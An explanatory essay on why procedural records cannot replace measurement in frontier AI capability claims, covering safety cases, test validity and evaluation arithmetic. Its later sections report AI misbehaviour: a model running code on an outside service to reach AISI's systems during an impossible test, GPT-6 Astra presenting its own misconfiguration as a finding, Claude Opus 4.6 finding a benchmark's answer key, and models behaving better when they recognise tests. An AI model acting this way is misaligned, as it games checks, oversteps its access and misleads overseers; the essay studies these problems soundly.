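# Procedural records in place of measurement in frontier AI assurance

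## Capability claims, tests and records: the terms of the problem

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The companies then state what each model can and cannot do, and other people rely on those statements to decide whether to train the model further, use it or release it. Such a statement can rest on evidence about the model or on evidence that competent people followed the right steps, and the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

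In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its new model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network on its own. The model completed two of forty hacking exercises, and the company had decided beforehand that any score under ten would count as safe. The report names the five evaluators, all experienced penetration testers (people who attack networks for a living, with the owner's permission). It also includes the protocol, with every step ticked, and the signatures of the heads of testing and safety. The results and records are all accurate. But nobody gave the exercises to a system or team already known to be able to break into such a network, so nobody knows what a dangerous model would have scored. The ticks and signatures would be the same whether it would have completed thirty exercises or only two. Even a dangerous model might have completed only two because the test software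 cut off any command that ran for more than a minute, and real intrusions need commands that run for hours.

### From test to decision

Real developers follow roughly this path, starting with a threshold, which describes an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law on frontier models, contains a typical example: a model reaches the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available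 in 2021.

No company can test that directly, because a direct test would require novices to make weapons. Developers instead test proxies, which are safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, and decide in advance what score would worry them. Anthropic staff have called that score a "yellow line". In a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the company's safety policy, one of them explained that once a model passes the yellow line, the company can no longer rule out that it has reached the real threshold, or "red line".

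The test produces a result, such as two exercises out of forty, and the company uses it to make a claim about what the model can do. Making that claim takes more judgement than the word "test" suggests. OpenAI describes its own determinations as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which can include scores, outside evaluations and attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

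Under the *Preparedness Framework*, one of OpenAI's safety policies, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These rules may change. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a revision was under way in August. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning,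 which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

Most people who read a capability claim were not involved in the test. Management reads the claim first. Under Anthropic's 2024 procedure, since replaced, a report arguing that the threshold was "sufficiently far away" went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the text quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Regulators and the public get a written account. OpenAI, for example, documents its assessments in model reports to satisfy the two bodies of law and publishes details in the "system cards" that accompany a launch.

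Outside evaluators come somewhere in between. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as a new class of professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators that would work inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Even generous access would only be a start, because, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states, access is not evidence. The same applies to the invented company. An outside evaluator who visited, watched the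 forty exercises and countersigned the protocol would only have added another true fact about procedure.

### The terms

A capability claim is a statement that a model can, or cannot, do a specified thing under specified conditions. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that, given suitable tools and access, the Astra model can discover previously unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's guidance for outside assessors uses a similar term, "safety claim". As Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), a safety claim has to be specific enough for evidence to test it, and should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A statement such as "our model is responsibly built" would be too vague to qualify.

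A rule-out claim is a capability claim that a model stays below a stated danger threshold. Anthropic made one in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

A process record, such as the ticked protocol, is a document showing who did the work, what procedure they followed and who approved it. A measurement is an observation, either of the model's performance or of a test's accuracy, that could have contradicted the claim. The model's score of two measures the model. Giving the same forty exercises to a team of professional intruders and counting how many they finish would measure the test, but the invented company has not done this. In OpenAI's guidance, Constantin lists separate questions for assessors about whether the evidence holds up and whether the team followed the conditions it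 had set itself.

Four further terms describe how a test can be better or worse. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives two examples of how a test can fall short. A quiz on hazardous facts overstates the danger of a model that knows the facts but refuses to share them. A count of refusals understates the danger of a model that refuses most requests but gives usable answers to the few it accepts. Both numbers may be accurate as a quiz score and a refusal rate, but they mislead when read as measures of danger. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends that evaluators write down what a higher score is supposed to mean, because an average over many questions and an estimate of which skills a model has mastered are different quantities.

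Coverage is how much of the claim's range of tasks, conditions and attempts the evaluators tested. If the claim is about corporate networks in general, but the forty exercises all involve small Linux networks, coverage is poor however well each exercise works.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. Even serious companies sometimes do it poorly. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, on the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (letting the model try many times and keeping the best answer) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking it to reason step by step). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

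A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates safe from dangerous levels of capability. If a harmless model and a dangerous one both get 98% on a virology quiz, the quiz no longer helps distinguish them, even if it was a good quiz two years earlier.

The last term is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry and aviation have used such arguments for decades. The invented company might argue that customers can use its model because it failed the forty exercises and therefore cannot break into defended networks. This assumes that a model able to break in would have passed the exercises, and the company has evidence for every step except that assumption. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must ultimately be about an outcome,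 namely that the system is safe enough. They regard a statement that a team tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques as a claim about process, which cannot replace a claim about the outcome. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

### The substitution and its boundaries

Process records take the place of measurement when a developer offers them as grounds for a capability claim even though the test behind the claim is invalid or too narrow to support it. Such records bear on whether the evidence is trustworthy, meaning free from error in how people produced, recorded and handled it. They do not establish its appropriateness, which is whether the evidence would support the claim even if it were free from error.

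Procedural records can replace measurement without anyone intending to mislead. The five evaluators may believe in their exercises, and the two people who signed may have read every page. An outsider also cannot always tell that the substitution has happened, because a developer with an excellent test might publish the same ticks and signatures and forget to include the evidence that the test works. An outsider who sees that this evidence is missing has reason to ask for it, but not to conclude that the claim is false.

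Safety engineers have long called a closely related problem "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises and merely confirm what their authors already meant to approve. Substituting procedural records for measurement is a narrower problem, since it concerns one kind of claim and one gap in the support for it.

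Fraud is a different fault, in which a developer invents a score or deletes the runs where the model did well. An auditor can catch it by comparing the report with the logs. The hypothetical company's test was uninformative, but its report matches its logs, so it would pass this audit and gain a third signature.

Missing paperwork is closer to the opposite fault. A team might run an excellent test but lose the logs or finish late, which would give a reader good reason to doubt a correct result. Breaking a procedural rule can even improve a measurement. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after its own deadline, and that the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. A reviewer who checked only the dates would have marked that round down, even though, by the company's account, the delay made the tests better.

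A developer that labels expert judgement as judgement is not making the substitution either. Anthropic admitted, when it announced its determination about Claude Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", including a survey of its own staff. Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, the company also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Readers who think the judgement is weak can discount it, because they know what kind of support it is. The substitution would begin if a later document presented the same opinions as a test result and offered the names and job titles of the people who held them as proof.

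### Why rule-out claims are the most exposed

A low score can come from a weak model or a weak test, which is most of the difficulty with rule-out claims. Claims that a model *can* do something mostly avoid this problem. If Astra finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a well-protected system, it has shown that it can, and a clumsy test would only have made that ability harder to detect. Positive results can also mislead, for instance when the answers were in the model's training data or the proxy is much easier than the real task. OpenAI cautions that some of its tests can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. Still, people can check a reported exploit by running it, whereas they have no comparable way to check a failure, which might come from a weak model, the exercises, the prompts, the one-minute limit on commands, or deliberate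 underperformance.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the test. Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any results, that the chance the model has the dangerous ability is *p*. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects the ability in a model that has it, and suppose for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. After a low score, the chance that the model is dangerous is

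p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p).

If *p* is 30%, a low score reduces the chance to about 4% when the test's sensitivity *s* is 90%, but only to about 26% when *s* is 20%, in which case the reader has learned almost nothing. A careful protocol and two signatures make it less likely that someone miscopied the score, and may make it more likely that the designers built a sensitive test, but the reader can't tell from them, or from the score itself, whether *s* is 90% or 20%.

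This matters because developers have relied heavily on rule-out claims. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observed that companies were relying primarily on "inability arguments", which hold that a system could not cause catastrophic harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. These arguments typically rest on capability tests, though the paper allows that they could in theory rest on an understanding of how the system works. Feakins and colleagues object to calling a system safe because its developer tested it just before release and found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, of which testing is only one part. That is a fair argument for keeping good records of how a model was developed, but it applies less well to claims about what a model cannot do. An engineer can usually explain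 how the choice of alloy affects whether a fan blade fails, whereas OpenAI itself cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation.

A score above the threshold triggers safeguards, delay and expense, so the people affected have good reason to look for a fault in the test. A score below it lets work continue, and if that score is wrong, the error may stay hidden until somebody inside or outside the company tries harder to elicit the capability. OpenAI has adopted two rules that guard against such errors. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and in some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence of a crossing. Under the second rule, the invented company would have treated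 its model as having crossed the threshold, provided that someone there had first asked whether forty exercises with a one-minute limit could rule anything out.

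## What records of procedure can show about a test result

The invented company has a test result (two of forty hacking exercises completed) and a file of records about how its staff obtained it. Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft, railways and medical devices have long worked with the same mix of results and records, and have often had trouble keeping the two separate. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that a safety case be divided into a safety argument, for why the system is safe, and a confidence argument, for why anyone should believe the safety argument. They called the pair an "assured safety argument".

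### Two arguments and the points that join them

Every claim in the safety argument must be about the system or its parts, and must help explain how the system avoids some harm. In Hawkins and colleagues' hypothetical example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is safe enough for routine use. Beneath it are claims that the designers have dealt with each hazard, such as low blood sugar, electric shock and infection. Test reports are at the bottom, as evidence for claims about the pump. A claim that the engineers were experienced would be excluded because it is not about the pump or its parts.

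The engineers' experience can go in the confidence argument only if the writer attaches it to a particular step of the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues call these places of attachment "assurance claim points" and draw each as a black square on a line in the diagram. If the square is where smaller claims support a larger one, the writer has to explain why the smaller claims are enough. If it is where the argument relies on background information, such as the list of hazards, the writer has to explain why that information is complete and correct. If it is where a piece of evidence meets a claim, the writer has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

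The invented company's argument would need squares of all three kinds. It moves from "the model cannot break into defended networks" to "customers can safely use it", it relies on a description of a defended network, and it uses the score of two as evidence that the model cannot break into one. The ticked protocol and the evaluators' names would attach to the square between the score and the claim. Evidence that a more dangerous model would have scored higher would also belong there, but the argument includes none.

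At each square, the confidence argument gives reasons to believe the step, lists the remaining doubts, and explains why they are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call a remaining doubt an "assurance deficit". They judge it by how likely an investigation would be to find evidence against the step, and how much that evidence would weaken the rest of the safety case. For example, if engineers claim that a program always returns a value but nobody has checked the code for infinite loops, they should ask how likely such a check would be to find one. The invented company has the same kind of deficit, because nobody ran the exercises without the one-minute limit on commands, and nobody can say how likely the model would have been to finish more of them.

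Hawkins and colleagues wanted the separation partly because combined safety cases grow so large. Writers tend to include anything that might bear on safety, which is almost everything. A combined document can also mislead readers by presenting a certificate of competence and a test score as two supports for the same claim, when the certificate only supports the belief that the score was obtained properly.

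Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, accepts only part of this scheme. He agrees that claims about confidence should stay out of the main argument, but thinks they make sense only where evidence is used to support a claim. In his view, background information often just defines a term, and a definition cannot be right or wrong. He also thinks the step from smaller claims to a larger one needs a justification, which he distinguishes from a claim about confidence. This disagreement matters to people who design notations for safety cases. It matters less here because both sides want a confidence argument where a test result is used to support a capability claim, and that is where process records can take the place of measurement.

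### Two requirements for evidence

Hawkins and colleagues ask for one argument that the evidence is trustworthy and another that it is appropriate to the claim. In their example, the safety argument for a pump relies on its design document. The document would be untrustworthy if a word processor had corrupted the file or if someone had cited an old version. Even an error-free document would be inappropriate if a patient had altered the pump, because it would then describe a different device. Checking the file would not reveal the alteration.

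The two doubts also need different answers, and neither answer in the example helps with the other doubt. The example's answer to the doubt about corruption is that nobody has reported relevant faults in the word processor and that tests of the real pump would expose a mistake in the document. Its answer to the doubt about tampering is that nobody has reported patients doing it and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

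Hawkins and colleagues insist on writing out separate arguments for the integrity of evidence and for its appropriateness, because integrity is generally easier to argue for. This explains much of how process records come to replace measurement without any bad faith. Someone can check in an afternoon whether the version number on the test report matches the released model. Finding out whether forty exercises measure the ability to break into a corporate network may take a new experiment, which may produce an unwelcome result. A team with a launch date will finish the easier argument first, and if the document has no separate space for the harder one, nobody may notice that it is missing.

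### Six ways a test can mislead

Hawkins and colleagues list six reasons why software testing may fail to support a claim. One is a faulty "test oracle", the engineers' term for whatever decides whether an output is correct. In AI evaluation, this is usually called a grader, and it may be a person, a script or another model. The table below separates problems that process records can expose from those they cannot, a distinction the original list does not make. The AI examples in the table are invented.

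| How the test misleads | Example in an AI evaluation | Can process records expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases do not capture the requirement | The exercises need only published exploits, while the threshold concerns finding new ones | Rarely. They can show that someone matched the exercises to the threshold, but not that the match is sound |
| Coverage is poor | All forty exercises use small Linux networks | Partly. A full list of the exercises lets a reader compare them with the claim, but the model's performance elsewhere remains unknown |
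| The oracle is faulty | A script fails a successful break-in because the model took an unexpected route | Rarely. They can show who or what graded the answers and under which rules, but finding wrong grades means marking some answers again |
| The testers do not follow the procedure | An evaluator stops after three attempts when the protocol requires ten | Yes, if the software logs each attempt |
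| The testers use the wrong version | The team tests an early snapshot and the company releases a later one | Yes, if the logs identify the exact model |
| Results become corrupted before analysis | A script silently drops the runs in which the model succeeded | Yes, if the team keeps the raw logs |

Process records are good at exposing the last three problems, which all concern trustworthiness. Badly chosen exercises and poor coverage concern appropriateness. Grading problems can be of either kind. A script that crashes at random makes the evidence untrustworthy, while a script that consistently applies a bad rule produces trustworthy evidence about the wrong thing.

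Even a "yes" in the table depends on the kind of record. A tick beside "ten attempts made" shows only that somebody ticked the box, while a log with ten timestamps is much harder to produce by mistake. A sufficiently detailed log can also help readers judge whether the test was appropriate. If the invented company published its software settings, an experienced intruder might notice the one-minute limit and see the problem, but only by drawing on knowledge of hacking that the record doesn't contain.

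Records can expose serious problems with a test result. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on the reliability of critical software, gives the conditions for counting 500,000 hours of operation as evidence. The software must have stayed exactly the same throughout, with no updates. The operating conditions must match those of future use, and failure detection must have been perfect. An engineer who cannot show which version was running therefore cannot count those hours as evidence. AI developers produce many versions of a model during training, so they could easily lose track of which one they tested, even though recording an exact identifier takes almost no effort.

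### The case for process records

Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, argued in 2006 that evidence about a product undermines confidence if the provenance of that evidence is uncertain. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) develops the point with the example of an air-to-air missile whose software must not cause a premature launch. The safety argument for one component relies on black-box tests, which feed inputs to the software and check its outputs without looking inside, and on analysis of a mathematical model of its behaviour.

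Black-box test results are evidence about the product, which is what a critic of paperwork would ask for. But Habli and colleagues point out that a reader also needs to know whether the testers were independent of the component's designers, whether they generated, ran and analysed the test cases systematically, and whether each test case can be traced to a safety requirement. They propose attaching a separate process argument to the test evidence. It covers the team's qualifications and independence, shows that the test cases address every defined safety requirement, and confirms that the team ran them on the final code and the actual hardware. Without this argument, they say, doubts about where the evidence came from could undermine the whole safety case.

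They demand the same information about the mathematical analysis, and this is the most persuasive part of their case. In their account, even a proof needs some information about its author, because engineers make mistakes in proofs as they do in code, proof tools can have flaws, and the mathematical model may not match the software that runs. If provenance matters for a proof, it certainly matters for a score on forty hacking exercises. A reader would learn almost nothing from an unsigned file containing only "2 out of 40", with no date, model identifier or description of the method.

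In AI, who did the work matters for a further reason, because eliciting a model's capabilities takes skill. The same model may complete two exercises for a novice evaluator and fifteen for an expert who knows how to prompt it and which tools to provide. The penetration testers' experience therefore has some bearing on whether the test could have detected a dangerous model, as well as on whether they recorded the score correctly.

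*Representing Process Characteristics to Increase Confidence in Assurance Case Arguments* (Jarzębowicz and Markiewicz, 2019) draws on earlier checklists and published safety cases to identify eight things to document: the piece of evidence itself, its authors, the process and tools used to produce it, its contents, its language, related documents and any reviews. It recommends including in the argument only the details that address a particular doubt. If the doubt is whether a list of hazards is complete, the authors' experience of identifying hazards is relevant, but a certificate in managing software projects is not. The invented company should therefore describe its evaluators' hacking experience and could leave out most of their other experience. AI researchers have proposed a similar format, Audit Cards, for reporting who evaluated a model and how.

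Some specialists put the value of process evidence much lower. *5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides on assurance cases, describes process arguments as arguments by "delegation" that have "minimal credibility", acceptable for consumers but not for producers. The distinction is reasonable. A hospital that buys an insulin pump may have to rely on the maker's procedures, but the maker can test the pump. An AI developer is likewise in a better position than anyone else to test its own model, so it has less excuse than an outsider for relying on procedure. But "minimal" is too low if it applies to every use of process evidence, because a producer that has done the tests still needs process records to show that they are genuine.

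### From a good process to a good product

Habli and colleagues are equally clear about the limits of process evidence. Civil aviation expects its most critical software to fail no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate only a rate of one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. They cite an estimate that testing to the billion-hour target would take 114,155 years.

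Since nobody can run that test, standards for critical software instead classify software by how much damage a failure could do and require a more rigorous development process at the more critical levels. A developer that complies can then claim enough confidence in the software to use it. Habli and colleagues see a "large inductive gap" in this reasoning. An inductive argument makes its conclusion probable but not certain, and they think that good tools and methods still leave the failure rate very uncertain. Process assurance shows the quality of what the process produced, such as test results and proofs, but somebody still has to explain how those results show that the software will do its job safely.

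They cite two other engineers who examined the link. Felix Redmill wrote in 2000 that the processes assigned to each level were value judgements, and that following them carefully did not necessarily achieve the level. John McDermid concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with fewer failures, though he did not regard this assessment as conclusive. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, sums up the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

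Habli and colleagues describe a systems engineer, responsible for the whole aircraft, who asks whether the software meets its required failure rate. The software engineer can reply only that the team followed the process for that level. That answer may comfort a regulator, they write, but it has little relevance to the system's safety. A chief executive who asks whether a model is below a danger threshold and receives a signed protocol is in much the same position as the systems engineer.

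Their remedy keeps the process evidence but changes the order of work. Engineers start from the claim about the product, decide what evidence would support it, and only then choose a process that will reliably produce that evidence. The more the argument depends on a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind it has to be. The invented company wrote a protocol, followed it, and then looked for a claim that the result might support. If it had started with the claim that its model cannot break into a defended network and asked what result would support that, it would soon have found that it needed to know how a capable intruder scores on the forty exercises.

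The aviation engineers had a better reason to rely on process than the company does, because direct measurement would have taken them longer than recorded history. The company could measure directly by giving forty exercises to a team of professional penetration testers, which might take a few weeks.

### How much good procedure adds

Extending the earlier calculation shows how the two requirements interact. All the numbers are made up for illustration. Let *s* now be the test's sensitivity when the team runs it properly, and let *r* be the probability that the team did run it properly, as judged by a reader who has seen the records. Assume that a badly run test detects nothing and, as before, that there are no false alarms.

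A dangerous model gets caught only if the team runs the test properly and the test then works, which happens with probability *rs*. It therefore gets a clean result with probability 1 − *rs*. A harmless model always gets a clean result. So a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1 − *rs*:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − *rs*).

If the reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous (odds of 3 to 7), the chance after a clean result is as follows.

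| | Probably run properly (*r* = 0.8) | Certainly run properly (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive test (*s* = 0.3) | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| Sensitive test (*s* = 0.95) | 9.3% | 2.1% |

Removing every doubt about procedure lowers the chance by only one and a half percentage points with the insensitive test, but cuts it by more than three quarters with the sensitive one. Good procedure therefore adds very little unless the test is valid. The reader is also better off with a sensitive test that may have been botched (9.3%) than with an insensitive test that the team certainly ran perfectly (23.1%).

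Procedure still matters, because *r* and *s* play exactly the same part in the formula. If the sensitive test's provenance is so doubtful that the reader sets *r* at only 0.3, the chance that the model is dangerous is 23.5%, about as high as for the insensitive test with perfect paperwork. Habli and Kelly's warning about provenance is correct on this arithmetic. However, a good set of records can raise *r* almost to 1 but usually does little to establish *s*.

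Rushby's 2015 report has a richer model of the same kind, in which testers may be wrong about the system, the specification or the oracle. In its illustrative figures, an incorrect system passes its tests 5% of the time if the oracle is correct and 30% of the time if the oracle is bad. A correct system always passes with a correct oracle, but only half the time with a bad one. A pass therefore cuts the odds that the system is incorrect to a twentieth of their previous value if the oracle is correct, but only to three fifths if it is bad. Rushby then adds a quality check on the specification, from which the testers derive the oracle, and finds that the check is useful only if it significantly affects whether the oracle is correct. A quality check on an AI test can be judged the same way, by whether it makes the test more likely to give the right answer.

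When the oracle is in doubt, a favourable result can even lower confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a claim supported by both testing and mathematical verification. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third. They also found cases where an entirely favourable second argument left the reader less confident than before. Rushby, in *Hugin Intro*, explains that a paradox of this sort arises because more successful tests can raise the suspicion that the oracle is passing everything. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems, but it is easy to imagine in AI. If a strong model failed all forty exercises, including five that a student could do, a sensible reader would suspect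 the grader or the test software before concluding that the model was harmless. Logs showing that the model's commands had actually run would then be very useful.

The same multiplication applies to whole safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies a fragment of an argument that a model is unable to cause harm through cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, one would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of the fragment's seven components. If six components reached that level but the seventh, a claim that the test would catch a dangerous model, deserved only 50%, confidence in the conclusion would be about 48%. More paperwork for the other six could raise it to at most 50%. These figures assume that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. The paper notes that several different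 arguments for the same claim might give more confidence.

The calculation with *r* and *s* also assumes, for simplicity, that there are no false alarms and that a badly run test detects nothing. Allowing false alarms makes a clean result slightly weaker evidence, because some harmless models would no longer get one. If a tenth of harmless models failed the sensitive test, the best figure in the table would rise from 2.1% to 2.3%. The second assumption exaggerates the value of procedure. If a botched version of the sensitive test still caught half of all dangerous models, the 9.3% would fall to 5.7%, and running the test carefully would make less difference.

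The formula also assumes that a team is as likely to run the test properly on a dangerous model as on a harmless one. But evaluators close to a deadline might stop early when a model begins to do well, telling themselves that something must be wrong with the test. In that case, the correct value of *r* is the one for dangerous models, which would be lower than the team's general record suggests.

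The most doubtful assumption is that good records are no evidence about *s*. A team that logs every attempt may also be more likely to notice a one-minute limit, and skilled evaluators probably do get more out of a model. If excellent records persuade the reader to raise *r* from 0.8 to 1 and *s* from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 24.6% to 14.6%. That is a drop of 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 from raising *r* alone.

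Most of that improvement comes from a belief that careful teams build tests twice as sensitive as those of other teams. This may be true, but it is a factual claim about AI evaluators, much like the claim that strict processes produce reliable software, which McDermid found the evidence did not support. Researchers could investigate it by measuring the sensitivity of many teams' tests and comparing the results with the quality of the teams' records. For a single test, measuring *s* directly would be simpler than guessing it from how careful the evaluators seem.

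## How a correctly run test can still fail to support the claim

Suppose the invented company's records prove that its evaluators ran the forty hacking exercises exactly as the protocol required. A reader still has to decide whether the model's two successes in forty exercises are good evidence that it cannot break into a defended corporate network. They are poor evidence if the exercises lack construct validity, or if the exercises have it but test too little of what the claim covers.

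### Arguing that a test measures the right thing

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly. A questionnaire on extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also act more extraverted, so its designers have to collect evidence that they do. Abilities such as reasoning or hacking pose the same problem, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence that AI researchers can borrow.

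In its argument, the invented company would first define "breaking into a network." The phrase might mean getting access to one employee's laptop or taking control of every machine, and a model might manage only the laptop. The company would then have to show that its exercises represent that ability. If real intruders have to avoid detection, but nobody is watching for intruders in any of the exercises, the test leaves out stealth.

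Next, the company would check that scores on the exercises track scores on other good hacking tests much more closely than scores on a French grammar test. Finally, it would list everything besides hacking ability that could have produced the score, and check each item. For example, a test that requires answers in a strict format partly measures the ability to follow that format. Bean and colleagues suggest testing this ability separately and letting the model retry when it gets the format wrong.

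Evaluators run into rival explanations for test results in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once misconfigured a hacking test so that it was impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had just given up, it would have scored zero and the log would have looked like an ordinary failure.

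GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave it some of the staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that the model had to run on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

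### How often benchmark designers make the argument

Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers argue for the validity of their benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring method). They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, excluded the ones that did not introduce a suitable new benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about the remaining 445.

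| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
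| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Presented any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half the papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions concerned something on which researchers disagree, such as "harmlessness".

These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently read the same 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so differences of a few points mean little. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. Most of these are academic benchmarks, which may be better or worse than the tests companies use to rule out dangerous capabilities.

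Still, all 445 papers had passed peer review at a leading conference. Peer review is a procedure in which qualified people read and approve work, and here they approved about 200 papers that contained no evidence of construct validity. A signature from the invented company's head of testing may count for more than a conference acceptance, but a reader would need to know whether that person had asked for such evidence.

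It is also harder to compare tests of AI models than tests of people. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to solve this statistically. Social scientists had explained many benchmark scores by a few hidden abilities without accounting for model size, and the main "ability" they found largely reflected size. Computer scientists had used scaling laws, which predict performance from size, but they ignored measurement error, and their estimates fitted the particular benchmarks too closely.

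Kearns combined the two approaches by assuming that a model's size affects its capabilities and that its capabilities affect its scores, with some error in each score. When Kearns fitted this combined method to results from a public leaderboard, it described the scores better than the social scientists' method did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law method did.

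This makes one common kind of evidence look weaker. If the invented company showed that scores on its exercises correlated with scores on a respected hacking benchmark, the correlation might reflect only that larger models do better on both. The company would need to check whether the correlation holds among models of similar size. But Kearns's method requires scores from many models, and a test that one company built for its own use may have scores from only five or six. A company with so few scores would learn more from a positive control.

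### When a model recognises the test

In March 2026 Anthropic published a report on how Claude Opus 4.6 handled BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions were strangely specific and structured like a benchmark. It guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) points out that the score then reflected both research ability and the ability to exploit the benchmark.

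A model that recognises a test can also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which is a bigger problem for safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the difference between how often a model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions and how often it shows it in conditions like ordinary use:

ED = P(test) − P(use).

In an invented example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. Other evidence shows that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when conditions look like a test. The differential is then −20 points, and the rate in use is 5% + 20 points = 25%, two and a half times the claimed limit, even though the test result was well below it.

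They also prove that an average score cannot show the size of the differential. Imagine one model that always behaves well in tests and never in use, and another that behaves well half the time in both. If evaluators draw half their runs from each condition and report only the average, both models score 50%, although the differential is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Averaging more runs doesn't help. The proof assumes that evaluators have runs from ordinary use, but in practice many have none.

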